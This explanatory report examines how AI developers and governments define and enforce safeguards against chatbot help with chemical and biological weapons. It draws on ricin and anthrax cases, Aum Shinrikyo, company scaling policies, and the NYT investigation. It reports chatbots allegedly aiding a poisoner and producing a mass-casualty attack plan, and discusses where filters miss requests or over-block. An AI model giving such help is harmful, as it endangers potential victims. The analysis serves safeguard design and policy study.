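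According to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*, a police officer stated in an affidavit that the wife had used ChatGPT to research dangerous combinations of prescription drugs, as well as the effects of ricin and two other plant poisons. The alleged poisoning involved prescription drugs, though it was unclear which ones, and nobody in the coverage accuses her of making or possessing ricin. The case therefore should not count as a ricin poisoning.

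Police arrested the woman in 2025 for attempted murder and other offences, but in April 2026 prosecutors dropped the charges of attempted murder and contaminating a drink for lack of evidence. She faces no pending charges. OpenAI says that it banned her account and cooperated with the police. The husband's suit could still succeed, because a civil court uses a lower standard of proof than a criminal one, but his account of what ChatGPT did remains an allegation.

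A chatbot can reasonably explain the effects of ricin, but the husband's more serious claim is that ChatGPT gave his wife practical help over several months with a plan to harm him. That help would be wrong whatever the substance, so if the allegations are true, most of the failure falls outside any rule about chemical and biological weapons.

### The dispute over where ricin belongs

The Tribune's *WMD and the new terror playbook*, an Indian newspaper commentary on the Gujarat arrest, counts toxins such as ricin among weapons of mass destruction. The law gives this view some support, since both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention cover ricin. A developer that promises to withhold help with chemical and biological weapons would therefore have trouble explaining why its promise excludes ricin.

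A public chatbot's refusal also does little harm to people with a lawful reason to make ricin. They are a small number of researchers, mostly in regulated laboratories where they have colleagues and procedures to rely on. Alexe recommends that developers treat toxins as part of a special CBRN domain, with filters that recognise requests about them and limit the replies.

MP-IDSA's account of the record, by contrast, suggests that ricin is mainly useful for targeted killing and causing fear. If so, it is a poor fit for rules meant to prevent thousands of deaths. Those rules justify drastic measures, including filters so broad that they make a model useless to professional biologists. The threat of a pandemic may warrant such filters, but the threat of one more ricin letter does not. Including ricin could also distort measurements of a filter's performance. A filter might score well overall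 by stopping nearly every request about this famous toxin, while missing less recognisable questions about contagious pathogens.

Calling ricin a weapon of mass destruction might also make it more attractive to extremists. Roul thinks they value it largely for its symbolism, and he recommends public communication that avoids amplifying their message. His advice resembles Bostrom's warning about clumsy attempts to hide an idea, and it is a reason not to answer every mention of ricin with an alarming refusal.

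The legal case is a good reason for developers to refuse help with producing ricin. Given the historical record, they also have good reason not to design their most expensive safeguards around ricin. They can do both unless they apply a single rule to everything they call a weapon.

### Rules that cover only catastrophe

Suppose a developer's only rule about poisons covers help that could cause mass casualties. A user asks how to make ricin and says they want to poison their parents. The developer's specialists would correctly conclude that the rule does not apply, because two deaths are not mass casualties. The model could then help plan a double murder, and the company could still accurately report that its model posed no significant risk of mass casualties.

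Anthropic deliberately limits its threat model in this way and, like most developers, has other rules for ordinary violence. Those rules may get less testing and weaker enforcement, because the expensive filters and outside specialists go to the catastrophic cases.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer should not neglect either kind of harm. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 20 murders by poison in a year and also created a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that killed 20 million people. That risk would also amount to 20 expected deaths. The murders would leave victims and court records from which the developer could learn, while the pandemic would almost certainly not happen that year and would give no warning. The developer can correct mistakes about poisoning after people have died, but it cannot count on a second chance with a pandemic. This is a fair argument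 for spending more on preventing a pandemic, but not for neglecting poisoning.

A rule against helping anyone poison a person, whatever the substance, would cover the parents and the conduct alleged in Charlotte. It is harder to apply than a rule about ricin because it depends on the user's purpose. Questions about dangerous drug combinations come far more often from people trying to avoid an accident than from poisoners, and refusing to answer could lead to a death. For medicines, a model has to look for signs such as a stated wish to harm somebody or an interest in hiding what happened. Users can conceal these signs, so the rule will sometimes fail.

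Toxin production is easier to handle as its own category. The model can refuse without working out the user's motive, so it also refuses a poisoner who doesn't reveal the plan. A nurse may need to check drug combinations several times in one shift, but has no reason to ask a chatbot how to make ricin.

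## Why spreading pathogens through the air is a category

A rule about making ricin covers a specific product, so a filter can look for requests about it. The request to ChatGPT about getting pathogens into the air was about releasing them, and someone could use the same advice with many agents.

### Why release is a separate hazard

One release of a pathogen into the air can expose everyone in a shared space, including people the attacker never meant to harm, because they all breathe the same air, whereas poison in a drink harms only those who drink it.

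People exposed to an airborne pathogen may not notice at first. Sarin makes people ill within minutes, so emergency services soon know something has happened. An infection takes longer to show. Measles symptoms, for example, usually begin one to two weeks after exposure. By then the people exposed have gone home or travelled, and their doctors see separate patients who seem to have an ordinary illness. According to *Biological weapons*, a page by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it would be difficult to tell whether a suspicious outbreak came from nature, an accident or an attack.

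Other routes share this problem. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of accidents and attacks, reports 751 infections, 45 hospitalisations and no deaths. Health officials at first blamed food handlers, and learned about a year later that the contamination was deliberate. A rule covering only airborne release would miss a request for help with such an attack, so a designer might do better to define the category as deliberate release of any kind and treat aerosolisation as its most serious form.

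UNODA says a biological weapon has two parts, an agent and a means of delivering it, and that almost any disease-causing organism or toxin could be the agent. A list of forbidden organisms would therefore miss any agent that nobody thought to include, as well as questions about release that don't name an organism.

Advice on release is useless to nearly everyone who asks for it, because they have nothing to release, but a chatbot cannot see what a user has. Few other protections remain by the time of release. Batalis points out that an agent that stays in its container infects nobody, but once an attacker has prepared one, the main safeguard left is for the police or intelligence services to find out in time. She adds that chatbots could help with the operational side of a release, such as finding weaknesses in security. Such questions contain hardly any biology, so a filter trained on laboratory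 questions could easily miss them.

### Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway, had tried biological weapons first. The journal article *Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the sect had a laboratory for toxins by 1990 and experimented with botulinum toxin, anthrax, cholera and Q fever. In 1993 its leader, Shoko Asahara, took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire on a supposed medical mission, hoping to bring back the Ebola virus. The article also reports attempts to release botulinum toxin in Tokyo in April 1990 and early June 1993, and an attempt with anthrax later that June, all of which apparently failed.

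Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, confirms that the sect used botulinum and anthrax in its attempted attacks. None of the 13 cases in which Asahara was convicted concerns a biological attack, but prosecutors limited the charges to speed up the trial, so the lack of a conviction is weak evidence about what happened. The sect's sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people and injured about 140. Its chemical attack on the subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,800, a figure based on the number of victims who later received benefit payments. The same leaders ordered the chemical and biological attacks, so a lack of will is an unlikely explanation for the biological failures.

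Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than people often suggest. Aum had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation, as well as laboratories, cultures and years to work. It still could not make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, and its biological program harmed nobody. Rosenau calls dissemination "a major hurdle" for any terrorists who want to kill on that scale. He also describes other hurdles, and later accounts leave open which steps went wrong, so the case doesn't prove that release was what stopped Aum.

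Rosenau partly blames the sect itself, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere impairs scientific judgement. A chatbot could have given members a second opinion that did not depend on pleasing Asahara, but a sect that murdered members it suspected of disloyalty might not have listened.

Bleek warns in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Efforts* that failed attacks may come before more successful ones, because repeated failure did not deter Aum and the lack of consequences emboldened it. The sect's sarin attacks fit this warning, although sarin is a chemical weapon and the failed attacks were biological.

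### The 2001 anthrax letters

Rosenau's article appeared in the summer of 2001. The anthrax letters began on 18 September that year, according to HSDL's *Amerithrax Anthrax Attacks*, a page in a US homeland security library. Doctors diagnosed the first case on 4 October, more than two weeks later. Five people died, including two postal workers to whom the letters were not addressed.

The investigation lasted more than eight years. In *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, the U.S. Department of Justice reported over 10,000 witness interviews and 5,730 environmental samples from 60 sites. It concluded in 2010 that a scientist, Bruce Ivins, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. According to the FBI, Ivins took his own life while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case against him. Finding the culprit took years even though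 the attacks were clearly deliberate, and it could be harder after a release that looked like a natural outbreak.

If the official finding is right, one person succeeded with anthrax where Aum, a well-funded sect, had failed. The review of accidents and attacks describes him as a US bioweapons researcher who stole the anthrax from the laboratory where he worked. He had professional training and access to the agent, which evidently mattered more than Aum's money and many members.

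Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known efforts of this kind by anyone other than a state. Two cases are too few to support a firm rule, and the letters did not cause mass casualties. The cases give some support to the view that know-how is scarce and worth withholding. But they don't show how much of it a chatbot could supply, and someone like Ivins would have been among the people who least needed one.

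### How the law treats delivery

Arms control has separated delivery from the agent for decades. Article I, as quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, bans agents and toxins whose type and quantity don't suit a peaceful purpose, and separately bans means of delivery designed for hostile use. A state could therefore break the treaty with a delivery system alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, munitions and related equipment, "together or separately".

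The test for delivery is useful to a chatbot designer because it excludes ordinary equipment. Hospitals and factories use many devices that put particles into the air, but the treaty covers only devices designed for hostile use. A chatbot has to judge a description instead of an object, but it can apply a similar test by considering whether the help a user wants makes sense for anything other than exposing people to something harmful.

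Newer rules also distinguish making a weapon from releasing it. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models passed in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), deals with catastrophic risks. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, these include a model giving expert-level help in the "creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer whose safeguards covered only creation would address only part of that risk.

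American research policy has also moved away from lists. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. One of these ways is increasing an agent's "stability, transmissibility, or ability to disseminate". The Fink report had already put weaponisation on its own list of seven in 2004, but the new policy covers a wider range of agents. The government describes the policy as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, and its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism or infectious material that can cause death, disease or other harm, as well as toxins from living things.

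Giving up a list makes it harder for scientists to check whether an organism is covered. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make the rules harder to follow.

The policy sends borderline cases to an independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. It also sets a threshold for how likely a dangerous result has to be. An experiment meets it if experts would expect such a result with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think the result is technically possible but highly unlikely. Chatbot designers can't wait 90 days to decide how to handle a message, but they can also set a likelihood threshold. Without one, a cautious reviewer could label almost any question about air and microbes as dangerous, since a determined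 reader might conceivably misuse the answer.

### Contagious and non-contagious agents

How much the release matters depends on whether the disease spreads from person to person. With anthrax or a toxin, nearly all the victims are people the release itself reached, so help with reaching more people directly raises the possible harm.

A contagious disease spreads mostly from patient to patient. If each patient infects two others and nothing slows the disease, a release that infects one person leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. A release that infects 100 people passes that number in the fourth round. The wider release gives the disease a head start of about six rounds, but it has much less effect on how far the disease eventually spreads.

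A rule on release therefore protects best against toxins and non-contagious pathogens. It would do little about the request for a measles virus that vaccines would not stop, because measles already spreads through the air on its own. For contagious diseases, rules on obtaining, making or altering the pathogen matter more. The US policy puts transmissibility and the ability to disseminate in the same item, which is reasonable for a funding ban that treats both alike. They are better separated in a chatbot's rules, because a filter meant to stop people from releasing microbes may otherwise block questions about how diseases spread naturally, which patients, parents and nurses need to ask.

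### Why a filter for the word "aerosol" would fail

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much ordinary medicine depends on knowing how pathogens spread through the air. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it did not clearly reverse that position until 2021. In the meantime, many institutions put more effort into cleaning surfaces than into improving ventilation. Hospital staff need to know which infections are airborne, when to wear a more protective mask and which patients to isolate. Schools and offices need advice on ventilation and filtration. A chatbot that refused to discuss these topics would make the next epidemic slightly worse.

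Laboratory workers have similar questions, because routine work can accidentally put microbes into the air. Batalis lists spills, splashes and equipment failures among the ways researchers get infected, and recommends more research into why containment fails. More people may need answers to these questions if NIH, the main US funder of medical research, changes its biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards, whereas they now centre on genetically modified material.

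Inhaled medicines are the hardest legitimate use to separate from this category. Questions from people with asthma about their inhalers are easy to recognise and answer. Companies that develop inhaled drugs and vaccines ask much more technical questions, because they want a substance to reach the lungs reliably, as an attacker would. A technical question may not show whether the people inhaling the substance have agreed to it, so a designer probably has to either refuse some legitimate questions or find out who is asking.

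A filter that blocked the word "aerosol" would stop most of these people. It would also stop climate scientists, who use the word for haze, dust and smoke, and anyone with a question about a can of spray paint. It would miss someone who asked in everyday language how to spread a disease through a building, as well as many people writing in other languages. Adding more words to the filter would catch more dangerous requests but also block more innocent ones.

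A better filter would consider the purpose that the whole conversation suggests. Most legitimate questions are about keeping something harmful out of people's lungs or getting a medicine into the lungs of a willing patient. The filter would block requests for practical help in exposing people to something harmful without their consent. Some facts serve both purposes, since an explanation of how to protect a building also hints at how it is vulnerable. So a model can freely explain why ventilation reduces infections, but should be more careful when a user asks it to find the weak points of a particular building.

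## Writing the categories into rules and thresholds

A filter that accounts for purpose needs a written definition of the purposes it should block. AI companies spread this definition over several documents. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the company's products. More detailed content rules determine what the model and its filters let through. A separate safety framework sets out how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection.

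### What the usage policies prohibit

Two clauses of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* directly address chemical and biological weapons. One forbids users to design, make, acquire, test or deploy such weapons, or to plan their deployment, and covers precursors and "delivery mechanisms". The other forbids modifying, designing or testing a biological or chemical agent to change its lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. Together they cover six of the Fink report's seven experiments of concern, all except changing the range of hosts a pathogen can infect. The page *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

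OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover the subject in one line, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", where the E stands for explosives. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not name chemical or biological weapons. Its closest clause bans facilitating illegal activities, such as by providing instructions for synthesising illegal or regulated substances. Google's *Policy guidelines* for Gemini list "guides for building weapons" among the outputs the chatbot should avoid.

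The three policies treat the requests that the Journal reported differently. Making ricin breaks all three, but it breaks Google's because ricin is a regulated substance. Anthropic's policy covers getting a pathogen into the air as a delivery mechanism, OpenAI's covers it as weapons use, and Google's covers it only as violence or terrorism. A measles virus that vaccines would not stop fits Anthropic's second clause almost word for word. OpenAI's rule covers it only if the virus counts as a weapon, and Google's example of regulated substances fits it badly. All three companies also ban facilitating violence, so the user who wanted to poison their parents broke every policy whether or not ricin counts as a weapon of mass destruction.

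A company can enforce a short, broad ban as strictly as it likes, but outsiders find such a policy harder to check. If a virologist asks OpenAI's model how a virus might become resistant to a drug, nobody can tell from the policy alone whether this counts as weapons development. Anthropic's clause appears under a heading about weapons, but its wording does not mention a hostile purpose, so it could cover even a virologist who studies resistance to protect patients.

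Each company therefore provides for exceptions. Google may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI grants them to specific partners, case by case, and may require written terms. Anthropic lets life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards, and may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. Google's approach suits teachers and novelists, who would never apply for a partnership, but someone has to judge each claimed purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic instead check the user beforehand.

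OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Some of the people it banned over poison questions may only have been testing the system, but that would still have broken the rules. Anthropic likewise forbids unauthorised jailbreaking, but adds that a blocked request does not by itself mean the user has violated the policy. This caveat matters because Anthropic's filters are deliberately broad enough to stop many innocent requests.

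### Prohibited, restricted and permitted content

Usage policies are written for people, and most are too general to train a filter on. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited uses, uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to its threat models, and clearly permissible uses. The company called this set of rules a constitution. It generated artificial requests and answers for each group and trained its filters on them.

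Developers can handle the middle group, usually called restricted or dual-use content, in several ways. A model can explain the general science but leave out practical detail. OpenAI trained GPT-5 roughly this way, to refuse any help with weaponisation and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A company can also pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, or reserve full answers for users it has checked. These options hinder honest researchers to very different degrees, so a designer who labels something "restricted" still has to decide how to restrict it.

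Fable 5's filter also blocks what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which is a group of requests that are very likely harmless but close to the dual-use group. The August 2026 update mostly shrank this margin. Keeping the margin separate from dual-use content is good practice because Anthropic blocks them for different reasons. It blocks virology because it believes the answers could help an attacker, and it blocks requests in the margin because its filter can't yet distinguish them from virology. A better filter would make blocking the margin unnecessary.

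The groups classify uses, so single facts often fall outside them. Anthropic writes that its strongest protections are not meant to stop people from obtaining one commonly available fact, such as a nerve agent's chemical formula, although they often block such requests. The reason is its threat model, in which an attacker needs help many times. A filter focused on such facts would also interrupt chemistry students more than anyone else.

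### Anthropic's thresholds

Strong filters use computing power and annoy legitimate users, so companies apply them only to models that could give dangerous help. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023.

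Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background was an undergraduate science degree. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams. Reaching CBRN-3 triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model by anyone other than a state.

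The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This first happened in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model reached CBRN-3 but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections and said that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. This is a reasonable way to deal with slow and inconclusive tests, but it means that an announcement of stronger protections is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

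The threshold named four kinds of weapon, but the filters Anthropic built to enforce it in the same release initially covered only biological weapons. The company was considering extending them. For requests about nerve agents, it therefore relied on the model's ordinary training to refuse, without the extra filters.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds and separates known weapons from novel ones. The threshold for known weapons still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, but adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This excludes help with a small quantity of a chemical agent, which someone could have argued met the old threshold. The change brings the threshold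 into line with the threat model and leaves smaller poisonings to the usage policy.

A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now prevents people from developing them. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team do work that otherwise requires recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is again the AI tools of 2023, and the weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

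That last condition seems to have loosened since the February risk report, in which Anthropic wrote of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic's online version history (2026) records a revision of this threshold in May, "to better track the threat model of concern", which may explain the difference. A threshold that starts at the level of COVID-19 covers more weapons than one that starts far above it.

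Anthropic's recent model reports call the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 is a high bar, and a model can fall below it because it can't replace a rare specialist, yet still help an expert team a great deal. A reader who knows only that a model is below CB-2 could easily underestimate its usefulness to skilled attackers. Anthropic classified the later Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty.

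The February rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For known weapons, it still plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet its own recommendation, but it does not guarantee this.

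The argument about competitors has some force, but a company can nearly always use it as an excuse, since there will usually be a less careful competitor. Someone judging Anthropic's safeguards should therefore give more weight to the protections it runs than to where it sets a threshold.

### OpenAI's "High" level and the rating of GPT-5

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. The framework treats biological and chemical risk as one category with two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it could use connected equipment to complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human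 intervention.

This is close to Anthropic's division between known weapons and novel ones. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, two years earlier than Anthropic's baseline, which in principle makes OpenAI's threshold slightly easier to reach. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI has its own clause about competitors, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

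OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could carry out tasks online. GPT-5 followed in August. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI said it was treating gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, as High in biology and chemistry. It described the decision as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Saying that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk is accurate shorthand, but it suggests a firmer finding than the company made.

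Press reports of a later downgrade are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's documents. In the system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, from November and December 2025, OpenAI continued to treat those models' reasoning versions as High in this category, though it may later have decided differently about GPT-5 itself. OpenAI could lower a precautionary rating if better tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold. The reports could also refer to something else, such as looser filters with an unchanged rating, or a different model sold under the GPT-5 name. Until OpenAI publishes a revised rating with its reasons, the downgrade is best treated as unconfirmed.

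Weaker safeguards might be justified if OpenAI lowered the rating because new tests showed that the model was less capable than feared. If it merely relaxed the filters because users complained about refusals, the model would be just as capable as before, with weaker safeguards.

Readers can also infer little about the ricin exchange from a High rating, because the framework counts severe harm in thousands of people. A model could give accurate instructions for a poison while rated well below High, or refuse every such request despite a High rating.

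### Google DeepMind's equivalent

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the term "critical capability level" in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company judges this against reference scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how an attack might happen.

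Anthropic and OpenAI define their lower thresholds mainly by education, and Google DeepMind by resources, which affects whom they cover. A trained biologist working alone with little money fits a rule about low resources better than one about novices. But Google DeepMind had no separate, higher level for expert teams designing novel weapons, so its framework was less clear about what would happen as models became useful to specialists. It also kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, whereas the other two companies had narrowed, or were about to narrow, their thresholds to the first two.

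Google DeepMind adds an early warning that a model should trigger before it reaches the level. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to trigger this warning, and the company took precautions. Within about three months, all three companies had strengthened protections for a model without establishing that it had crossed their threshold. They used different tests and definitions, so their agreement is modest evidence that chatbots had become more useful to attackers around that time.

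None of the three sets a separate threshold for chemical weapons. This is convenient because some expertise overlaps, but it makes a rating hard to interpret. A model could reach High on its knowledge of biology while mediocre at chemistry, or the reverse. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5 referred to biological harm, though the category covers both. A designer could avoid the ambiguity by testing and reporting the two separately, even if the same safeguards follow.

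### The rules that governments have written

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In the EU, the frameworks mainly influenced later guidance, since the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, two years before Anthropic published its first policy.

That guidance is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, but Meta declined. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists CBRN as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition of CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which is mostly a concern about novices, and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, which applies to experts too.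 It covers the steps from designing a weapon to releasing and using it.

The code also covers CBRN accidents, which the company thresholds leave out. If a well-meaning researcher follows a chatbot's bad advice and infects a colleague, no usage policy about weapons would apply. The code requires developers to consider such cases if they could be severe enough.

Signatories to the code define their own tiers of risk, explain which they consider acceptable, and submit their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The code itself sets no limit on how capable a model may be. The act's obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. For safeguard designers, the main effect is that a regulator can now ask why the company set its threshold where it did.

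SB 53, which has applied in California since January 2026, covers both the creation and the release of weapons. It sets the threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. That threshold is far below the scale of COVID-19. An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway would probably meet it, but would fall well short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic says that its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that it handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, these include its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anyone assessing whether the company meets California law therefore needs to read that framework rather than rely on the better-known scaling policy.

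The law excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This writes into statute the argument that everything is already public. The exclusion clearly covers a chatbot that repeats an encyclopaedia entry. It is much less clear whether it covers an answer that combines twenty public papers and corrects a user's mistake, since every fact may be public even though no other source presents them in a similar form. The developer, which has the most to gain from a generous reading, will usually be the first to judge whether the exclusion applies.

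Like the European code, SB 53 sets no capability threshold. Large developers must publish a framework describing their own thresholds and how they reduce the risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including violations of their own framework. A weakness of this approach is that it makes vague promises legally safer than precise ones, but companies can no longer quietly ignore what they have published.

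NIST's guidance is voluntary. After objections such as the Johns Hopkins Center's, the final version of its profile on generative AI, from July 2024, renamed the category "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The new name addressed the complaint that the draft ignored what a model might do besides giving information, but the profile still did not treat the four kinds of weapon separately, as had been requested. In January 2025 NIST issued a second draft of separate guidance on managing misuse, which added an appendix on chemical and biological risks. Developers can use these documents as a checklist of what to consider, but the guidance does not determine which answers a model should give.

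### Sorting four requests

Four requests illustrate how these rules apply. A doctor asks how to treat a patient who has eaten castor beans. A student asks why ricin is banned. A hospital asks how to stop airborne infections from spreading between wards. Another user asks for help producing a biological weapon.

The doctor's question mentions a plant that contains a notorious toxin, but it is permitted because the answer is about recognising and treating the illness, and a refusal could harm the patient. The model doesn't need to verify that the user is a doctor, because a parent whose child has swallowed the beans should get safety information too, along with advice to call a poison centre or emergency services at once. To guard against bad medical advice, and not because of any weapons risk, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review Claude's recommendation before the doctor uses it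 to treat someone, and requires that the patient know AI was involved.

An imprecise filter could mishandle a doctor's question about treating a poisoned patient. Fable 5's filter diverts toxicology but is supposed to let through more clinical work, and this question falls into both categories. A rule should explicitly give patient care priority, or the outcome will depend on the doctor's wording.

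The student's question is also permitted, and a good answer would correct its premise slightly, since the treaties allow some research and medical use. Explaining this requires history and law but no details of how to make the toxin. Google's educational exception would cover the question, but no exception is needed, because discussing a ban does not help anyone break it. If the student then asked how people produce ricin, the model should decline that part and could continue discussing the history.

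Infection control is also permitted, because the hospital wants to reduce exposure and published guidance for health workers already covers isolation rooms, masks and ventilation. Some follow-up questions would come closer to the restricted group, such as an engineer's request for a detailed model of how contaminated air would move through a particular building. A public chatbot can explain the principles and recommend a specialist, while a service for verified hospitals could reasonably do more.

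All three companies' rules prohibit requests for weapon production, though Google's use broader language. Claiming to be a scientist, a novelist or a safety tester does not change this, because the claim is easy to make and none of those people needs a working weapon from a chatbot. The model should decline without suggesting a safer-sounding version of the request, and the company may review the account.

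A toxicologist who wants detailed laboratory help to develop a treatment for ricin poisoning would be a hard dual-use case, unlike any of the four. Under a three-part scheme, the toxicologist would get general science from the public chatbot but would have to apply for verified access to get the laboratory help.

Capability thresholds affect how reliably a company enforces these decisions but do not change them. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections, including the extra filters, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with only ASL-2 protections. The same ban on weapon production applied to both, but on Sonnet 4 it depended much more on the model's own training to refuse. Anthropic accepted this because it judged that a successful jailbreak of Sonnet 4 would help an attacker less.

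## Measuring whether a model gives real help

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 weaker protections than its more capable models because it judged that Sonnet 4 would be less useful to an attacker. Nobody can test such a judgement directly, since that would mean letting untrained people try to make a weapon. Researchers instead set models exam questions, ask specialists to review what a model writes, compare plans made by novices with and without a model, and watch novices attempt harmless tasks in a laboratory. The laboratory trials come closest to a real attempt, but they can take months, so developers rely heavily on the quicker methods when deciding whether to release a model.

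### What a knowledge test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists, about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model scores a point only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of early 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

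This shows that the model has knowledge an attacker might want, but a test like this has no user in it. An expert wrote each question, described the problem in the correct terms and included the details that matter. A novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may leave out the important detail. Some of the work also depends on practised hands, which no written answer can supply. A co-author of the largest laboratory trial so far writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that o3's result left the main question open, namely whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

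A low score is somewhat better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model that lacks the information can't give it to users. But a model may also score badly because it refuses to answer or because the testers prompted it poorly.

### The New York Times investigation

Specialists can judge things that a multiple-choice test leaves out, such as whether a long answer is coherent and whether its mistakes would stop somebody who followed it. The companies made their April 2026 argument about public information in response to a review of this kind, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Scientists had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with chatbots.

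In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, was testing an unreleased chatbot for its maker when it produced a plan for an attack meant to kill many people. He was so shaken that he went for a walk. He was alarmed partly because the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". He has signed a confidentiality agreement and won't name the product. Its maker added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

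The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A scientist in the Midwest, who stayed anonymous for fear of professional reprisal, supplied a long answer from Google's Deep Research tool. That scientist acknowledged that the answer contained errors but thought it could still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

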